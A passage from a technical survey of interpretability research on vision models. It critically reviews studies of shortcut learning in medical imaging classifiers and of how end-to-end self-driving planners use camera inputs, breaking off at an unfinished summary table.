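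The most powerful probe tested on V-JEPA 2.1 got 60.8% of scenes right, whether the frames were in order or shuffled. With a single frame, it got 15.7% right. The probe needed several frames but not their order, perhaps because an object that vanishes is missing from some frames whatever their order. The test had only 51 scenes, so it could have missed a small effect of order.

Frame order mattered more on a second benchmark, which pairs similar videos that require opposite answers. V-JEPA's score fell from 95.1% to 72.1% with shuffled frames and to 10.6% with a single frame. The single-frame score is so low partly because a probe that receives nearly identical frames from both videos tends to give the same answer for both. When Punzo and colleagues trained the probe on randomised labels, its score fell to 10.1%, so the probe's capacity alone doesn't explain its success.

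Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, tested for scene bias with videos that place a person from one clip against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Given the middle frame, CLIP predicted the person's action in 4.3% of videos and the action matching the background in 15.1%. When the background came from a weather forecast, it predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89.1% of the time.

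InternVL3, a model that answers questions about video, named the person's action more often and the action suggested by the background less often when it was given more frames. Larger versions also recognised more of the actions, but still made errors caused by the background. Removing the background altogether cut a convolutional video model's background errors from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%.

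Zhou and colleagues measured behaviour, so their results don't identify which parts of a model carry information about the background to its answer. The attention-blocking experiment suggests why ordinary accuracy can hide the problem. Blocking attention within three time steps reduced the physics probe's accuracy to near chance but lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 3.4 points. A video model with the same weakness might still recognise bowling from the alley. Researchers could look for the responsible heads by filming one action against two backgrounds and patching between the clips, provided the person's movements match frame by frame.

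## Studies of medical imaging models

Besides signs of disease, a medical scan may show which hospital took it, what treatment the patient has already had or what a doctor suspected, and a classifier can use any of these as a shortcut. Researchers had found several such shortcuts by testing the behavior of models, mostly convolutional networks, before anyone looked for the parts of a ViT responsible for them.

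### Hospital markings, chest drains and skin markers

Many of these cues come from ordinary medical practice. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) cite pneumonia classifiers that could identify which hospital system had taken an X-ray. This helped them predict pneumonia because it was more common in some hospitals than in others. In photographs of skin lesions, plasters mostly appear next to benign lesions, while rulers and ink marks tend to appear next to malignant ones.

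Chest drains are a particularly harmful cue because doctors insert them to treat pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so a model that responds to drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a test of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. The network's AUC was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

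DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated one such failure. They trained DenseNet-121 models in the same way as several recent papers on detecting COVID-19. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in publications and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single clinical centre in the United States, so any consistent difference between the sources also separated positive from negative cases. The models did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Models trained on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region, also did much worse on images from elsewhere.

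The researchers considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network didn't cause it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

Heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had as large an effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative X-ray raised the log odds by 6.57.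 These figures come from individual images, but they show directly that a medically irrelevant mark could change the model's answer.

An external test can also miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so some of the performance that remained on the Spanish data may not have come from signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of that remaining performance. This is a good reason to examine a model's internals even after it has passed an external test, although they found the shortcuts by editing pixels and did not locate them in the network.

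Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers designed to detect a particular cue. Image sharpness and contrast were enough to distinguish positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

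### An attention head for text in the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched the 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 for one that picks up the text hospitals stamp on X-rays. On an X-ray with "D CLINO" in the top-left corner, one head in layer 8 put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch. In 123 of 200 X-rays, the head gave the average corner patch more than twice as much attention as the average central patch. Across those 123 images, the nine corner patches received about 15% of its attention, compared with the 4.6% they would get if attention were spread evenly. The researchers found similar heads in two other ViTs.

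They then used inpainting to replace the corner with plausible tissue. The head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in the 123 affected images and did not rise in the rest. This is good evidence that the corner markings draw the head's attention. But the model was trained on ImageNet, not on X-rays, so the head can't have learned a medical shortcut. It may respond to small, high-contrast details, since contrast in the corner predicted which images were affected.

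To see whether the head matters for diagnosis, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched it off in a ViT fine-tuned on chest X-rays:

| Heads switched off | Diagnoses changed, affected images | Diagnoses changed, other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main head | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| That head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Switching off the heads had no greater effect on images where the text attracted attention than on other images. The paper concludes that the shortcut is spread over more heads and that testing a model's outputs can't reveal it. Backup heads make this possible, but the results are equally consistent with a classifier that doesn't use the text. The inpainting experiment measured only the head's attention. Comparing the classifier's diagnoses before and after inpainting would test more directly whether the text affects them.

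Muhumuza and Kalenzi also suggest that fine-tuning on X-rays may entrench this behaviour, because the share of affected images rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. That is a difference of only two images in 200, so fine-tuning left the head's behaviour almost unchanged, as one would expect if nothing in the training favoured a change.

### Neurons for rulers and red skin

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, searched for shortcuts in a VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. Their tool, SemanticLens, collects the image patches that most activate a neuron, passes them through a second model and averages the results into one vector. Here the second model was a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions. SemanticLens labels the neuron by comparing its vector with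 written descriptions, and uses an attribution method to estimate how much the neuron contributes to each diagnosis.

The descriptions included signs from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma by its asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. SemanticLens found neurons for valid signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion, and others for rulers, plasters and red skin. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the "not melanoma" answer, while rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

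The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. In the second, they retrained the network after removing images with artefacts and pasting rulers and plasters at random onto the rest, so that these objects no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both remedies improved accuracy on images without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

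Removing the neurons did not stop the network from relying on the shortcuts. When the researchers added a red tint to the test images, the pruned network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. The labels were therefore useful mainly for identifying which training images to change. Crowd workers looking at ImageNet examples, not dermatologists, helped to validate SemanticLens's interpretability scores.

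Applying SemanticLens to ViTs required a further approximation because the attribution method that finds the relevant part of each image wasn't available for them. Dreyer and colleagues instead used maps of where a neuron was active. That location may be far from what triggered the neuron, as with the "despair" feature that fired on a patch of floor.

### One shortcut from suspicion to retest

Pahde and colleagues tested whether they could remove shortcuts from ViTs as well as convolutional networks. In one experiment, they drew a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, on 20% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset and on no other images. They trained a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 on the altered dataset, then tested both with the circle on every image. The ViT's accuracy fell from 81% to 27%, and the share of other lesions it classified as melanoma rose from 4% to 85%.

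To find the shortcut without knowing about it in advance, the researchers grouped the ResNet-50's decisions by the internal channels that contributed to them. Images with the circle formed a distinct cluster. The researchers then represented the circle as a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in activation space that separates images with a cue from images without it. In the ViT's last layer, a CAV gave a random image with the circle a higher score than one without it 97% of the time, compared with 90% for the best single neuron.

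One way to suppress the shortcut is to retrain the model with a penalty for using that direction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda\left(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot h\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $a$ is the activation, $f(a)$ is the score for a class, $h$ is the CAV and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The gradient term measures how much the score would change if the activation moved along $h$. A simpler method subtracts the direction from the activations without retraining. A third method does not use the CAV and instead penalises the model for responding to the pixels where the circle lies.

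| Model | Method | Accuracy without the circle | Accuracy with the circle on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 81% | 27% |
| ViT-B/16 | Penalty on the CAV | 81% | 31% |
| ViT-B/16 | CAV subtracted | 81% | 30% |
| ViT-B/16 | Penalty on the pixels | 77% | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 87% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | Penalty on the CAV | 86% | 76% |
| ResNet-50 | CAV subtracted | 82% | 59% |
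| ResNet-50 | Penalty on the pixels | 84% | 51% |

The CAV penalty worked well on the ResNet-50 but barely helped the ViT. The ResNet-50 reached 76% accuracy on the same kind of image, so the circle can't have hidden too much of the lesion. The penalty also helped the ResNet-50 more than the ViT with two other shortcuts. When every endoscopy image had a timestamp, the penalty raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 62% to 96% but left the ViT's at 42%. When every chest X-ray was brightened, it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 44% to 79% and the ViT's only from 25% to 31%.

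The ViT still misclassified more than two thirds of the images with circles, even though the penalty had reduced the average sensitivity of its output to the circle's direction from 1.47 to 0.00. A likely explanation is that the circle also changes the activations in other directions. For example, if the circle shifts an activation by (3, 4) and the CAV is (1, 0), training the model to ignore the first number removes the effect of the 3 but leaves the effect of the 4. An auditor who checked only the sensitivity score would have approved the model despite these errors.

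Searches for shortcuts can also fail. PCX, a method that groups a model's decisions by the features behind them, missed the timestamp shortcut that the researchers had planted in the ViT. The groups reflected clinically valid features, and none focused mainly on the timestamp, although adding it to every test image lowered the model's accuracy from 93% to 42%.

All these before-and-after results concern artificial cues. Pahde and colleagues also detected real pacemakers, rulers and plasters, but did not report how suppressing them affected accuracy. They did not break down their results by age, sex or skin tone, and the paper describes no review by clinicians.

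In the Goodfire paper *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe more generally how training against an internal signal can fail. The concept may move to another direction, or it may remain in the activations in a more complex form that a linear probe can no longer read. On Waterbirds, removing a linear direction from DINOv2 could leave information that a quadratic probe still recovered. They therefore recommend checking a trained model with several kinds of newly fitted probes.

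Their method also penalises a model for relying on a chosen concept, but lets the concept remain in the activations. For chest X-rays, they used an SAE to identify spurious concepts automatically. They report ceiling accuracy for the worst combination of diagnosis and cue. This suggests that internal features can sometimes guide retraining better than Pahde and colleagues' ViT results indicate. However, the test used a confounded dataset, so it doesn't show how the model would perform at another hospital.

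### Sparse autoencoders in radiology, mammography and pathology

Some early studies of medical SAEs involved models that write reports. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) used SAE features to generate reports on chest X-rays. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied MAIRA-2, which combines an image encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model. MAIRA-2 can also take in text, such as the reason for the scan and the patient's previous report. An analyst who finds a "pneumonia" feature in its language model would have to check whether the feature responds to the X-ray or to the text.

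Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on two image encoders, the general-purpose ViT DINOv3 and the biomedical model BiomedParse, which has a different architecture. They used 909,873 CT and MRI slices from ten institutions and kept the scans from three of them for testing.

With BiomedParse, ten SAE features recovered 87.8% of the AUC that the full activations achieved on recognising anatomy. The full activations had an AUC of 0.907, so the ten features reached about 0.80. The percentage makes this result look stronger than it is, because random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and would recover 55%. A more informative result came from a control with random weights. An SAE could reconstruct up to 91.5% of the variation in an untrained BiomedParse's activations, but its features reached an AUC of at most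 0.651. The useful features therefore depended on what the model had learned, and good reconstruction alone did not show that an SAE had found them.

The AI model MedGemma described the 100 most coherent features from each encoder. In a separate run, it chose the correct description out of five for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features. Guessing would get about 20 right for each encoder. The four incorrect options described randomly chosen features, so many may have been easy to rule out. Wesp and colleagues list expert evaluation as a next step. Their dataset excluded scans with disease, so the study shows that SAEs can find features for organs and scan types but did not test whether they can find features for tumours.

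Two mammography studies examine tasks closer to diagnosis. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained an SAE on Mammo-CLIP, whose image encoder is a convolutional network. The most active features often matched the regions marked as masses or suspicious calcifications, but Nakka also found confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions. *Mammo-FM* (2025) used an SAE with 16,384 features to explain predictions of breast cancer risk. It ranked the features by Shapley value, a way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, and described the ranking as causal. But a Shapley value measures a feature's contribution to the model's score, not to the patient's risk, so a feature that responds to a particular scanner could rank highly if the model relied on it.

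In pathology, *SCALE* (2026) trained an SAE on UNI2-h, a model that represents each small tile of a microscope slide as 1,536 numbers. The SAE expands these into 12,288 features. The aim is to produce counterfactual explanations, which describe how a slide would have to differ for the model to give another answer.

### Why medical images are harder to test

Such explanations are attractive because real counterfactual images are scarce. A researcher can photograph the same collie on grass and on carpet, but can't X-ray the same patient on the same day with and without pneumonia. Most of the experiments above relied on edits, such as swapped letters, pasted rulers and drawn circles. Edits work best for cues outside the anatomy of interest. A chest drain is harder to remove from an X-ray because the editor has to invent the lung behind it.

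A medical model's features are also harder to name. Almost anyone can recognise a feature for grass, but recognising one for an arrangement of cells may take a pathologist, and the feature may not match any term pathologists use. SCALE treats each feature only as a candidate concept. Pahde and colleagues warn that unusual behaviour in a model can reflect a valid but rarely used clinical sign, so someone with medical expertise has to decide what to suppress.

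When Pahde and colleagues subtracted the circle's CAV from a VGG-16 on every image, the model's accuracy on ordinary skin images fell from 85% to 42%. They attribute such losses to edits that also remove valid information overlapping with the shortcut. When they made the edit only under certain conditions, such as when the CAV detected the circle, accuracy stayed at 84%.

A model's detection rate for a rare disease is hard to estimate precisely because there are few positive cases to test it on. DeGrave and colleagues had 408 positive X-rays in their first dataset and reserved a tenth, or about 41, for testing. If a model detected 37 of the 41, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from about 77% to 96%. Comparisons before and after an edit, or between groups of patients, would be even less precise. SAEs may also overlook rare findings, since the features they missed in artificial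 tests by Korznikov and colleagues were mostly rare.

Differences between scanners often affect the whole image, so a heatmap has no specific location to highlight. In the ViT trained with the brightness shortcut, grouping individual decisions revealed the affected X-rays, but looking for unusual neurons did not. *EXPOSE* (2026) uses SAEs to look for pathology representations that are robust across domains. It cites work by de Jong and colleagues showing that current pathology models aren't robust to differences between medical centres. The paper on MedCLIP cites a similar finding that no architecture was consistently robust across four large chest X-ray datasets.

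### Performance at a new hospital

None of the results above shows that a mechanistic finding predicted a model's failure at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues observed such a failure, but they measured the loss of accuracy before looking for its cause. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the same attention pattern in X-rays from a second source, but didn't show that it affected the diagnoses. Wesp and colleagues used scans from other institutions, but tested only the recognition of normal anatomy. Pahde and colleagues tested their edits on cues they had added themselves.

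None of these results shows that a mechanistic finding improved a clinical decision. *CRAFT* (2026), which traces failures in medical models that combine images and text, notes that early mechanistic studies of vision-language models did not examine clinical failures.

Researchers could test the prediction by identifying a shortcut using data from one hospital, recording which patients at a second hospital they expect the model to misdiagnose, and only then checking the results. Their predictions would have to be more accurate than simpler ones based on, for example, the model's confidence or the type of scanner. To find out whether the explanation helps doctors, researchers could give two groups of radiologists the model's output, add the mechanistic finding for only one group, and compare their diagnoses.

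## Studies of driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a planned path, without separate programs for detecting objects and predicting their movements. Because cars rarely change speed or direction abruptly, a model that continues the car's recent motion will often match what a human driver did, even if it makes little use of the camera. In 2026, several groups applied SAEs, ablation and image editing to driving models to determine which information affects the path.

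### From camera image to chosen path

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a planner that is simple enough to describe in full. Its inputs are one image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route command (straight, left or right). It works in five steps:

1. A frozen ViT turns the image into 32 × 32 visual tokens of 384 numbers each, which a small convolutional network then adjusts.
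2. A learned matrix turns the car's motion and the route command into one more token, the query.
3. Four transformer blocks update the query, which collects information from the visual tokens through attention.
4. An MLP turns the final query into 50 candidate paths, each covering the next five seconds.
5. A second MLP predicts the error of each path, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest predicted error.

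The error is the average distance between the planned positions $\hat{y}_t$ and the positions $y_t$ where the human driver actually went:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t \rVert_2$$

Other driving models use transformers in different places. These are the models in the studies below:

| Model | Transformer parts | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gagvani and colleagues' planner | ViT image encoder and four planning blocks | MLPs propose and score the paths |
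| Alpamayo 1 | Image encoder (27 blocks), language model (36 layers) and path generator (36 layers) | Made by Nvidia |
| GTRS | Layers that combine the image with candidate paths | The image encoder uses convolutions |
| iPad | Encoder that refines candidate paths through attention | Scores each path as a whole |
| DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM | 28 to 30 layers for video and action | Built on models that generate video |

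### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from recorded data, and researchers compare that path with the one in the recording. No car follows the plan, so it doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated car follows the plan, so the next image depends on where the car ends up.

If a planner steers slightly too far to the left in an open-loop test, the next image still shows the road from the human driver's position, so the error can't build up. In a closed-loop test, the next image shows the road from further left, and the planner may correct its mistake or make it worse.

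Open-loop error also counts any departure from the human driver's path as a mistake. A planner that gives a parked van more room than the driver did scores worse, although its path may be safer. Gagvani and colleagues' planner had an average error of 1.40 metres, slightly lower than that of three comparable planners (1.48 to 1.50), but this figure doesn't measure how often the planned path would hit something.

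The NAVSIM benchmark lies between the two kinds of test. It simulates a car following a four-second plan and checks whether the car collides with anything, leaves the road or commits other faults. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so they don't brake or swerve in response to the car. A later version adds generated scenes of what could happen after the first plan.

### Features for the route, the speed and the image

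Gagvani and colleagues trained an SAE on the planner's final query. The SAE had 384 features, no more than the number of entries in the query, and 24 were active at a time. Features that tended to be active together formed four groups, which corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route command with 98.3% accuracy.

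The route command was one of the planner's inputs, so this result shows only that the command is still easy to read from the query after four blocks, not that the planner worked out the route from the road. The accuracy was 99.8% for "straight", 92.9% for "left" and 86.4% for "right", which is possible only if roughly 77% to 90% of the scenes were "straight". Always answering "straight" would therefore be right in that share of scenes.

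To measure how much the image mattered, the researchers took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three commands and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 21 km/h. They then divided the variance of the SAE features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Route command alone | 26.1% |
| Motion history alone | 24.0% |
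| Command and history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

About a third of the variance involved the image, so the features weren't just copies of the command and the speed. But the shares depend on the chosen settings. Two histories as different as standing still and driving produce more variation than two similar speeds would have. Variance in the features also doesn't measure their influence on the path. A red light might change only a few features and still determine whether the car stops.

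### Edited traffic lights and steered features

The researchers tested the effect of such details by editing the images and leaving the other inputs unchanged. An object detector and a vision-language model proposed a suitable edit for each scene, and an image generator made it. The researchers started with 1,000 scenes and produced 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign.

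In one example, changing the traffic light from green to red strongly affected a few features, and the planned path went from driving ahead to a full stop. This is good evidence that the light affected that decision. But the paper doesn't report how often the planner stopped across all 193 edits, and some edits went wrong or had no effect on the path. In one image, the generator added an oddly placed stop sign and deleted some parked cars. In another, it added a clearly visible stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter.

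If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become more active when a red light appears, and directly increasing its activity should make the planner brake. Gagvani and colleagues compared these two effects for the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. The effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected if they were unrelated. Their correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to these objects explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

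Some individual features worked much better. Raising the best braking feature increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations on average, and the effect was consistent across all 64 scenes tested. However, this feature was the best of 340, and the scenes were the 64 where it was already most active.

A further test shows why it's risky to label a feature by the scenes in which it is active. The researchers measured how each feature's activity correlated with the planner's output on ordinary scenes, then checked whether steering the feature had the effect this correlation suggested. For path curvature, the correlation predicted the direction of the effect for only 40.3% of features. Raising a feature that is active on bends can therefore make the path straighter.

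### A small gain in accuracy

Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner. They trained a small adapter network to predict the errors of the MLP that scores the paths, and added its corrections to the scores. The adapter's inputs were the SAE features, the candidate path and the original score. Two controls had the same design but replaced the SAE features with other inputs.

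| Input to the adapter | Reduction in path error | Average rank of the chosen path among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | – | 16.7 |
| Original query activations | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Encoder trained from random weights | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| SAE features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

Most of the gain came from adding an adapter, since the controls achieved about 80% of it. The SAE version reduced the average error of 1.40 metres by about 4.8 centimetres, only about 0.8 centimetres more than the better control did. The paper does not report how much the results varied across repeated training runs, so this small advantage is uncertain. The researchers measured it on scenes they had not used to train the adapter's weights, but they also used those scenes to decide when to stop training.

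### Erasing one object at a time

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), vision-language-action (VLA) models combine vision with the reasoning abilities of large vision-language models. They can describe a scene as well as plan a path, but a sensible description doesn't show that the path depended on the right objects.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tested this dependence in Alpamayo 1. They used inpainting to erase the detected objects one at a time from 210 front-camera images in the driving dataset nuScenes, which gave 3,062 pairs of images. For each pair, they measured the average distance between the model's mean planned paths with and without the object.

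Erasing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Erasing red lights moved it more than erasing green ones (0.76 metres against 0.23), although the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. These averages suggest that the model responds to relevant objects. The results for individual objects were much less convincing, and in one scene a tennis racket had the largest effect.

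Alpamayo 1 generates paths with some randomness, so Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank within their scene, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. The researchers conclude that the model relies on several objects at once, so no single object determines the path. This is plausible, since a driver facing two red lights and a pedestrian would still stop if one of them vanished.

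But random variation in the paths could produce the same instability. Running the model repeatedly on the unedited image would show how far the path moves without an edit, but the study reports no such baseline. Larger objects also had larger effects, which may reflect the size of the edit as well as the importance of the object. Erasing an equally large piece of empty pavement would help separate the two. The experiment also blacked out the other cameras and used a single still image, so the model may behave differently with its usual inputs.

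Panda and colleagues then compared the model's internal activations before and after each erasure, focusing on the token that passes information from the language model to the path generator. In 16.9% of cases, this token changed less than the median but the accuracy of the planned path changed more than the median. They call these cases "silent" and suggest that the object's influence bypassed the token.

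Splitting two measurements at their medians, however, puts cases in all four resulting groups unless the measurements agree perfectly. If the measurements were unrelated, each group would hold about 25%. Noise in either measurement could therefore account for some of the silent cases. The researchers acknowledge that comparing activations can't identify which internal computations caused the change. Patching the token from the original run into the edited run would test whether it carries the object's influence.

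### A car ahead and a traffic light

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied GTRS and iPad. They placed an SAE just before the part of each model that scores the candidate paths, so every path had its own set of features. GTRS is easier to analyse because it predicts separate scores for collisions, progress, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other criteria.

Several GTRS features were active when a car was directly ahead. The researchers replaced these features one at a time with their average values and measured the change in each score. The features affected the collision scores, as one would expect, and the effect was much stronger for paths that would hit the car. They also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model learned a correlation, because when a car is close ahead, both cars are often approaching a light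 or an intersection.

If the model stops because of the car ahead rather than the red light, it is using a shortcut that could fail when no other car is waiting. The intervention is evidence that the "car ahead" features influence the score, but the researchers selected the scenes where those features were most active. They did not separate the two cues, for example by comparing red lights with a car ahead to red lights on an empty road. The model already complied with traffic lights 99.87% of the time on the benchmark, so the shortcut may have little effect there, but it could have a larger effect where cars and lights occur in different combinations.

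In the study's clearest result, removing the rear camera's image from iPad's input did not change the SAE features, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the prediction back to that camera. The gradient check supports the SAE result, because an SAE might miss a change that a gradient would reveal. Adding a camera to a car doesn't help a planner that has learned to ignore it. The researchers suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM's data may have the same problem.

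### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero. They chose the first because it lowered several of the model's scores, and the other two because they were closely correlated with the first. The table shows the effect on NAVSIM, where higher scores are better.

| Measure | With the SAE | With three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
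| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The fairest baseline is the original model, which scored 0.524 without an SAE. The gain over that baseline is 0.069. The gain of 0.096 is larger because it is measured from the model with the SAE inserted, which scored lower.

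Even this smaller gain may not carry over to new scenes. The researchers don't say which data they used to choose the three features, and they report no separate test set. If they used the evaluation scenes, the result overstates the benefit. They also don't compare the gain with the effect of removing three random features.

Such a control matters here because the score was sensitive to small disturbances. The paper lists five SAEs of the same basic type, all of which reproduced more than 96% of the variance in the activations. Driving scores with these SAEs ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 even though no features had been removed, and the highest was better than the original model's score.

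The loss of progress could also explain the improvement, because a car that covers less ground in four seconds has fewer opportunities to hit something or leave the road. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative, and their examples do show paths that keep to the lane better. Comparing the edited model with the original driving at a lower speed would show how much of the improvement came from better choices of path. The researchers don't describe what the three features represent, so the edit didn't depend on understanding them.

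### What driving world models represent

A driving world model learns to predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, trained dictionaries on three layers each of DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM. Their own version of the dictionary uses blocks of up to four directions and lets each block contribute to neighbouring tokens, because a road covers many tokens.

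A benchmark of 300 front-camera images, taken on 50 drives in four cities, tested what the dictionaries captured. A graph for each image records the lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, along with relations such as "ahead of" and "in the same lane". Four of the benchmark's 11 tasks test whether a single feature or block can locate a kind of object, and the other seven test whether a linear classifier can recover relations and states from the whole reconstruction.

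These are some results for the new dictionary trained on the smaller of two datasets, averaged over the nine layers. F1 combines the share of the object that was found with the share of the marked area that is correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the road | F1 | 0.65 |
| Locate cars | F1 | 0.32 |
| Locate traffic lights | F1 | 0.05 |
| Tell whether one vehicle is to the left of another | Balanced accuracy (chance = 0.5) | 0.95 |
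| Tell a stationary car from a moving one | Balanced accuracy | 0.80 |
| Tell a red light from a green one | Balanced accuracy | 0.66 |

No single block located traffic lights well, though the models may still represent them. DriveWAM divides an image into only 8 × 14 tokens, so one token covers a much larger area than a distant light. The test for colour also used only 17 lights. Still, an auditor checking how these models respond to red lights would have no reliable feature to start from.

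Tao and colleagues generated the reference labels automatically and used the validation images during development, so the exact scores are less certain than scores on new, hand-labelled images would be. Their block dictionaries reconstructed the activations better than ordinary SAEs did, explaining 75% of the variance on the larger dataset compared with 68% for the SAEs. However, the comparison allowed 64 blocks or 64 SAE features per token, and each block can hold four numbers, so the block dictionaries could use up to four times as many numbers.

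### Preventing simulated collisions

In the same study, the researchers then edited the models' activations in scenes where the planned path led to a crash. They screened plans for more than 75,000 scenes per model and selected 16 cases, eight from SimWAM and eight from a version of DriveLaW. The human drivers had not crashed in any of these scenes. All 16 came from the data used to train the dictionaries.

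The benchmark supplied a list of blocks that located cars or roads well. For each crash, the researchers searched through blocks, strengths, directions and combinations for an edit that removed the collision without causing other faults. They then repeated the chosen edit twice with new random noise.

| Outcome | In the run used to choose the edit | In all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
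| Passed every driving check | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The drop from the first column to the second shows how much the choice of edit depended on one run, even though the scene stayed the same. The paper's two main examples, both in SimWAM, avoided the collision and passed every check in all three runs.

In the first example, the unedited model planned a path that hit a box truck. Within one block, the edit added a direction that was active on the rear of cars. With the edit, the car approached about half a second later and stayed at least 1.25 metres from the truck. Adding each of three random directions in the same block did not prevent the crash. This control supports the choice of direction, but three is a small sample. If random directions prevented the crash half the time, all three would still fail one time in eight.

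The researchers suggest that information about vehicles had too little influence on the original plan. But they had fitted the direction on another scene to make the car slow down, so its success doesn't show that the model had underused information about the truck. The edit also worked when they applied it outside the part of the image containing the truck, so it may simply make the car slow down whether or not a truck is there.

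In the second example, removing a road-related block changed the timing and position of the path, and the car avoided a delivery truck. One of three random rotations of the block's contribution also avoided the collision, so the effect was less specific. The evidence for the "road-related" label is stronger. In 122 other scenes, the block tended to be more active when vehicles covered less of the lane ahead, and the correlation was still 0.445 after the researchers adjusted for the recording and for the areas of road and vehicles in the image.

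Both edits were very large. The researchers measured their size as

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert C_{\mathrm{edit}} - C \rVert_F}{\lVert C \rVert_F}$$

where $C$ is the table of activations before the edit and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is its overall length. The ratio was 10.34 for the first edit and 2.54 for the second, so the first change was about ten times as large as the activations themselves. Removing a single block can also exceed 1, because the contributions of different blocks partly cancel in the intact model. Activations this far from normal may have effects that say little about ordinary driving.

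To work as a practical repair, the edit would also have to be harmless in scenes where the original plan was safe, because slowing down for a truck that isn't there could cause a different accident. Tao and colleagues leave generalisation to new scenes for future work, and the simulation couldn't show how drivers behind the car would react.

### From correlation to the road

The four driving studies reached different stages between finding a correlation and improving a car on the road:

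| Study | Correlation | Intervention | Benefit on held-out data | Closed loop | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
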